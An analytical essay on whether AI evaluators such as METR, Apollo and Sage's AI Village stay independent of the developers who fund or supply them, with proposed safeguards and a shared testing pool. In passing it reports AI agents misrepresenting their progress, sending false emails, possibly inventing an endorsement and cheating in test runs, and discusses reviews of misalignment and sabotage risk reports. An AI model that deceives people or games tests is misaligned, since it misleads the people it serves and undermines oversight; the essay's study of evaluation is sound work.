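METR is a better test of whether access softens criticism, because it has relied heavily on developers for information and free tokens. In October 2026 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

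METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw private examples that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so in that respect its access made it more critical of the company.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion. Its March review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), was also fairly favorable. METR had seen an unredacted version of the report and wanted more analysis in places, but found that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly. METR's agreement isn't evidence of bias if the risk really was low, and METR gave its own reasons for thinking it was.

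METR also lets readers see how its opinion changes after it deals with a company. In May it published both the original and an updated version of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, with an appendix on the differences between them. METR based the update on changes it expected Anthropic to make. Readers can therefore check whether METR withdrew a criticism because Anthropic had fixed the problem.

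METR's October review shows that an evaluator can depend on a developer for access and still criticize that developer severely. It doesn't show what a charity with three employees would do in that position, and it can't show whether METR would have been harsher without the access.

### Testing the Village's wording

No one has published a systematic comparison of how Sage describes different developers' agents. Researchers could make one from the Village's posts and the transcripts Sage has released. They would first collect every published finding about an individual agent, such as "Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at mahjong", then remove the names of the model and its developer, and any nicknames or puns that identify them.

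Two people would label each finding positive, negative or neutral without knowing which model it was about. They would also label its tone as harsh, mild or affectionate, and note any words that imply intent. If they agreed on 80% of the labels when chance alone would produce 50% agreement, their Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, would be (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which is decent but not excellent. At least one of them should think that fears about AI are exaggerated.

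A higher share of negative findings for OpenAI wouldn't prove bias, because its agents may have behaved worse. So a separate group should read the transcripts behind the findings, also without the models' names, and rate how serious each incident was. Sage's descriptions would then show bias if they used milder words for one developer's agents than for another's after equally serious incidents.

The sample would probably be small. Suppose the researchers collected 30 findings about each of two developers, and half of all the findings were described negatively. The standard error of the difference between the two shares would be √(0.25/30 + 0.25/30), or about 0.13. Chance alone would produce a gap of up to 1.96 times that, or about 25 percentage points, in 95% of such comparisons. If Sage described 60% of OpenAI's findings negatively and 40% of Anthropic's, the 20-point gap would be very weak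 evidence of bias.

A comparison of this size could easily miss a real bias. In medicine, the effect on conclusions was 67% against 50%, a gap of 17 points. Using 30 findings per developer would reveal a gap that large about one time in four. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 130 findings per developer. Comparing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with one another would require a larger gap, about 31 points with 30 findings each, because three comparisons create more chances for a false alarm.

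Even 130 findings could be weaker evidence than they seem if many came from one agent or one episode. For example, a single misreading led to dozens of false emails about Heifer. Blinding would also be imperfect, since anyone who follows the Village would recognize a complaint about a hostile computer as Gemini's. A gap could show that Sage favors a company without showing why, since its staff might simply like Claude.

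Swapping the names would avoid several of these problems. Researchers could give all the writers the same transcripts, with the agent called "Claude" for half the writers and "Gemini" for the other half, and compare the descriptions. Any consistent difference would have to come from the name, since the behavior would be the same. Sage could run this test most easily on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which already writes its agent profiles and could summarize the same logs hundreds of times under different names.

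## Safeguards against dependence and what each one costs

Blind tests can reveal slanted descriptions only after a charity has written them. To prevent the slant, a charity has to change who pays it, who supplies its models, or who can check its work. Each change means spending money, losing access or taking more time.

### Refusing developers' money

METR takes no funding from AI companies. METR's *Why donate?* also rules out donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" cover gifts made through donor-advised funds, which wealthy people often use and which a ban on personal gifts alone would miss. A donor-advised fund is an account at another charity that legally owns the money but normally sends it where the donor asks.

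Developers' wealth can still reach METR through investors and pooled funds. The ban covers employees but not investors, and METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, whose main donor is Eric Schmidt, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn. Both men invested early in Anthropic. METR also accepts money from pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. If an Anthropic employee gave to a pooled fund without mentioning METR, and the fund's staff then chose METR, the gift would arguably not be "at the direction of" the employee.

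The ban on gifts from AI developers' employees will become more expensive in 2027, when many of Anthropic's employees can start giving away their shares. METR can probably afford it, since it raised $71 million in commitments in six months without such gifts. Sage could have adopted the same rule cheaply in 2025, when its only known gift from a developer's employee was $25,000 from Erik Jenner. A charity with enough money to last nine months would find it much harder to turn down a million dollars.

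METR promises to reduce other conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in the assessments they affect. For example, it disclosed that one of the people assessing Anthropic was discussing a job there. A stricter policy would have kept that person off the project, at the risk of losing someone the study needed.

Refusing cash also leaves METR dependent on the companies for free tokens and cooperation. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the project's design and smaller decisions. It objected to redactions only when they passed a relatively high bar, and it tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies. It left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

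One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The reader also read METR as admitting that it dropped the unflattering claims to protect its relationships, which goes a little further than METR's own explanation. Cutting weak and irrelevant claims is reasonable, but the cuts would still favor the companies if METR was less strict about weak claims that flattered them. Only METR's staff can know whether it was.

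### Charging developers for the work

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, takes the opposite approach and asks companies to pay the market rate. It argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in older industries, at least until the field has better arrangements. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses any payment that depends on the result and takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on its evaluation.

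These rules prevent a company from openly buying a good result or rewarding one later with a donation. They also keep donors from subsidizing safety work for some of the world's richest companies. But Apollo still has a reason to please its customers, who can give their next contract to someone else.

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as payment or API credits, though some decline it, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI promises that payment never depends on the findings. The offer covers assessors who work with OpenAI, so it is weak evidence of what Sage could get for running released models in public.

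### Telling readers who pays

Disclosure doesn't prevent influence, but it helps readers see where to look for it. Epoch AI discloses the most of the three charities, though its list of paying clients can omit jobs worth less than $30,000. A developer could therefore pay for several smaller jobs without appearing on it. One of the clients is METR, for which Epoch AI helped build a software engineering benchmark in 2025. That matters to anyone who treats the two as separate sources on what AI can do.

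Epoch AI also says it owns semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio and because any gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. Tallinn defends his own investments in much the same way. Epoch AI doesn't name the stocks or state their value, so readers can't tell whether it owns part of a company whose models it tests. Now that Anthropic is publicly traded, a charity could also unintentionally acquire its shares through an index fund.

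Sage discloses less on its website. AI Digest's "About" page invites donations but lists no donors and no conflict-of-interest policy. Sage's 2025 fundraising appeal disclosed much more, including its past grants and three detailed budgets, but it is now 18 months old. Readers can also check Open Philanthropy's announcement of its $550,000 grant to Sage for AI Digest.

| | METR | Epoch AI | Sage |
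|---|---|---|---|
| Donors' names | On its website | On its website, from $70,000 | In its 2025 appeal |
| Size of each gift | Mostly not stated | Mostly stated | Mostly stated, up to June 2025 |
| Paying clients | European AI Office | Listed, with small jobs sometimes omitted | None named |
| Free model use | Disclosed, without its value | Not mentioned on its funders page | Requested in 2025; no gift reported |
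| Conflicts of interest | Public policy | Public questions for choosing partners | No policy on its "About" page |
| Own AI investments | Not mentioned on its "About" page | Disclosed, without amounts | Not mentioned on its "About" page |

Sage could close most of these gaps in a day by publishing a current list of its donors and any donated model use, but a donor who wants privacy may then give less or go elsewhere.

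A contract can also prevent a charity from being open, as Epoch AI found with FrontierMath. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors, and one agreement treats its own terms as confidential, so an assessor that signs it can't show readers what it agreed to. Readers know some of the terms because OpenAI chose to publish them. Charities that plan to disclose their terms need to get permission before they sign.

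### Opening the Village's records

Sage's strongest safeguard is the data it shares. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* contains about 1.14 million turns of computer use, 123,000 chat messages, 165,000 memories that the agents wrote for themselves, and most of the screenshots. Sage updates it roughly every week. If Sage describes one company's agent too favorably, an outsider can find the episode in the data and dispute the account.

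Researchers must apply for access to the data, and Sage reviews each request by hand. They must agree to cite the project, protect people's identities, use the data only for research, and not train AI systems on it without written permission. They must also tell Sage about anything they publish, but they don't need its approval. Sage could turn away a critic, though there is no sign that it has done so. It could also sell a developer permission to train on the data, which would create a new financial tie.

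The dataset may help settle whether Sage receives free model use, because it records each agent's token usage. An outsider could download two versions a month apart, multiply the increase in tokens by each developer's list price, and compare the total with Sage's stated spending. If Sage spent $10,000 in a month when its tokens would have cost $30,000 at list price, it probably had credits or a discount. The calculation would have to allow for the lower prices that developers often charge for text their systems have recently processed, or it could suggest that Sage got free use when it had paid the normal price.

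Outsiders can't check everything because Sage has not released the Village's code or the exact prompts sent to the models, though it may give the prompts to vetted researchers. A dated log of changes to the scaffold helps researchers avoid mistaking the effect of a new instruction for a change in an agent's character. Sage also warns that its AI-written summaries contain errors because the model that wrote them had no access to the agents' computer sessions.

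Sage's largest grant for outside analysis is $6,000, which would pay for a little over a week of work at the roughly $270,000 a year Sage budgeted for each position. That is enough to test one narrow claim but not to review a year of the Village. The grants also make outside analysts financially dependent on Sage, and a researcher who wanted a second grant might hesitate to accuse Sage of bias. Another funder should therefore pay for any serious audit of Sage's descriptions.

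Little of the outside work published so far compares developers. Two guest posts on AI Digest's home page examine particular models, both of them versions of Google's Gemini. One treats Gemini 2.5 Pro as a case of "compounding misalignment", and the other is the essay by Kozobarich and Horwitz. Outsiders therefore seem drawn to the same models that behave dramatically as Sage's own writers are, though Sage chooses which guest posts to publish.

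Sage's datasets cover only the experiments it ran, so if its staff rejected a goal because it might annoy a developer or fail to interest a donor, the transcripts would contain no trace of that decision. Sage does give others a limited say in which experiments are run. Through an AI Village project at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, it lets trainees run their own experiments on the Village's computing budget, though it must approve each one first. Sage could show how it uses this power by publishing the proposals it turned down, with a line of explanation for each.

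### Paying list price and finding more funders

A charity that pays list price isn't indebted to the developer and has no credits to lose. It also avoids the temptation to run one company's agents longer because they are free. At its later 2026 size, the Village would pay roughly $430,000 a year. A computing grant like Epoch AI's would cover that. Even a project that pays full price can lose access if a developer retires a model or closes its account.

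A cheaper safeguard is to accept credits but set each agent's hours before counting the credits. If Anthropic then gave the Village free use, the savings would go into general funds and Claude would get no extra time. Sage would still have a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, but the gift couldn't change which agents get the most chances to succeed or fail.

Finding more donors helps a charity survive the loss of one. Suppose it has reserves for *R* months of full spending and loses a funder that supplied a share *s* of its income. If its other donors keep giving and it doesn't cut costs, the reserves will last *R*/*s* months. AI Digest had nine months of reserves in 2025, which would last 12 months if it lost a funder that supplied three quarters of its income, or 36 months if the funder supplied a quarter.

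Raising money from many donors takes staff time, and a team of three has little to spare. Having many donors also does less for impartiality than the formula suggests if they all have similar beliefs.

Governments could provide money from outside this circle. METR earns a small part of its income from advising the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI, and the UK's AI Security Institute is one of its supporters. Epoch AI has worked for the same EU office and for Britain's technology department. But governments have their own priorities, and some want secrecy. Epoch AI prefers work it can publish but makes exceptions for sensitive government projects. Companies may also be more guarded about showing their internal records to a charity that advises a regulator.

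### Who can stop publication

Funding matters less if the supplier can't block publication of the results. OpenAI's published contract excerpts let assessors use their work for noncommercial research, but only if OpenAI approves each publication in writing. They also treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the publication clause doesn't limit approval to those grounds. One excerpt ends most of the secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the findings would mostly be of historical interest.

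METR got better terms for its report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and could suggest corrections, but had no right to approve it. They could also withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of their private information. Readers would not know if a fifth company had taken part, disliked the findings and left. METR offered this option partly to maintain good relationships, so it gained control over the text by giving up some control over which companies appeared in it.

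Sage doesn't need a publication clause while it uses only models that anyone can buy or download. That is an advantage over METR, and Sage would be unwise to give it up for a few days of early access.

Some testers also need legal protection. Trying to make a model break its rules can violate the developer's terms of service, and the developer could close the tester's account or, in principle, sue. A safe harbor is a promise by a developer, or a law, that protects people from these penalties if they test in good faith and follow certain rules, such as reporting dangerous flaws privately first. Software companies have made similar promises to security researchers for years. The main difficulty is writing rules that protect honest testers without also protecting people who want to misuse a model.

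At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". A legal safe harbor would let more outsiders test models, but it wouldn't fund their work or give them access to unreleased models.

A safe harbor would also cover only part of Sage's legal risk. The Village's agents use other companies' websites and write to strangers, and a promise from Anthropic wouldn't stop a charity from complaining that a Claude agent had invented its endorsement. Sage's rule that its staff must approve messages to strangers is more useful against that risk. The OpenAI dismissals suggest that a safe harbor for testers also may not protect the employees who answer their questions. *A Plan to Fund Independent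 Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a protected channel through which assessors could report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate, and employees would need something similar.

### Standards for evaluators

Several groups are now trying to write common rules, but many of the people writing them have a stake in the result. METR contributed to the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard and to another standard, STREAM, according to METR's *Careers*. Practitioners' help is valuable because they know which terms matter, but they are unlikely to write a rule that would disqualify themselves. A rule on donors' undisclosed investments, which Joe Bak-Coleman has complained about, is one example.

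Developers are writing standards too. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design tests that measure what they are meant to. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* summarizes what assessors should disclose: the system they tested, its tools and scaffold, how they elicited its abilities, the resources available, and how they checked the results. Sage already discloses much of this for the Village. The summary doesn't mention who paid for the test or who could veto publication. OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check.

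The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has also produced its first best-practice document for outside evaluators. The network has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. UK AISI, the British member, hopes the document will make evaluators' results easier to compare. Better methods would leave less room for friendly or hostile interpretation, but a charity that follows them can still depend on one donor for its next test.

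### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that changing who pays auditors can make them more honest comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required some industrial plants to have their pollution audited, but let them choose and pay their own auditors. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. If all the plants reported as over the limit really were, auditors had passed almost nine in ten of the violators.

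The researchers ran a two-year randomized trial with 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. As 3ie, a nonprofit that supports evaluations of development programs, describes it, 240 plants stayed in the old system and 233 entered a new one with several changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant couldn't shop for a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee.
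3. Independent agencies repeated a random sample of the measurements, in what the researchers called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report to hide it.

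Because the trial introduced these changes together, it can't show how much each one contributed. For instance, random assignment might achieve little if nobody checked the auditors' work. Still, the old system is similar to the market in which AI companies choose and pay their evaluators. Rules like Apollo's would not fully correct the incentives in that market, because an auditor can be lenient to win next year's business even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result.

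The comparison is weaker for Sage because no developer hires it. The trial's central pool and back-checks are the parts most relevant to the Village. A central pool could replace requests for credits, and the Village has almost no back-checks.

### A common pool for testing AI

Koivula and Tlaie want the leading AI companies to pay into a fund that would choose and pay assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its investment in general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. The smallest contribution would be about 23 times the Village's estimated model bill at its later 2026 size. The fund would set minimum requirements for assessors and move them to a different company after a fixed period, as Britain requires for auditors of listed companies.

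In a version closer to the Gujarat trial, the pool would also keep a list of qualified testers and draw one at random for each new model. It would set the fee in advance and buy the tokens itself. A second team, also drawn at random, would repeat a sample of the tests on the same version of the model.

The lottery would suit METR's kind of work better than Sage's, because the Village runs models from every major developer side by side. For the Village, the pool could buy equal hours for each company's agents and pay another team to repeat some of the experiments. Repeating five randomly chosen weeks a year at the Village's June 2026 size would cost about $11,500 in model use and infrastructure, plus staff time to set up the runs and read the transcripts.

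Agent behavior is harder to check than factory emissions. A plant's emissions change from day to day, but the back-checks compared readings of the same pollutants at the same places with a legal limit. An agent can behave differently in each run, and there is no set limit for exaggeration. If a model cheats in 10% of runs and two honest teams each run it 20 times, there is about a 21% chance that only one team will see cheating. A pool that penalized every disagreement would therefore punish a lot of honest work, so it should compare rates over many runs and have the second team read the first team's transcripts.

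Secrecy is another obstacle, because every tester in the lottery for unreleased models would need strong security. Even METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen an API key for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Small charities might fail the security requirements, leaving so few testers in the lottery that a company could guess who would be drawn next. The pool could avoid this by keeping separate lists for released and unreleased models, and Sage would need to qualify only for the list for released models.

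Participation would also have to be mandatory. Gujarat could require audits, but the companies in METR's 2026 project could leave at any time. A developer with something to hide could opt out of a voluntary pool. Koivula and Tlaie point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for independent assessments in some cases, which might provide a legal basis for a lottery in Europe.

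The hardest question is who would run the pool, since whoever ran it could become a more powerful funder than Coefficient Giving is now. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, should bring the first members together and provide the initial money. An independent nonprofit would then manage the fund, partly to address antitrust concerns about competitors pooling resources. The forum's own AI Safety Fund began similarly, under the Meridian Institute.

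The Frontier Model Forum shouldn't choose the testers. It says its member firms use outside assessments "where appropriate" (Frontier Model Forum, 2025), which leaves the firms to decide when a test is needed. Governments could make participation compulsory, but they have their own interests. The US government has already cut off one of the Village's agents through export controls, and an official who controlled the pool could use it to favor or punish particular companies. An independent board would be safer, but it would be hard to find members with no ties to the field. Koivula, for example, was a fellow at the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded.

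Dividing the work among the companies, a nonprofit and a public agency would limit the damage any one of them could do. The companies would pay a fixed levy, the nonprofit would hold the money and publish its criteria for testers, and the agency would run the lottery and hire the back-checkers. A tester rejected by the nonprofit should be able to appeal to someone else and remain free to buy a released model and test it with other money. Otherwise, the pool would become the one funder a charity might fear to offend, in place of several.
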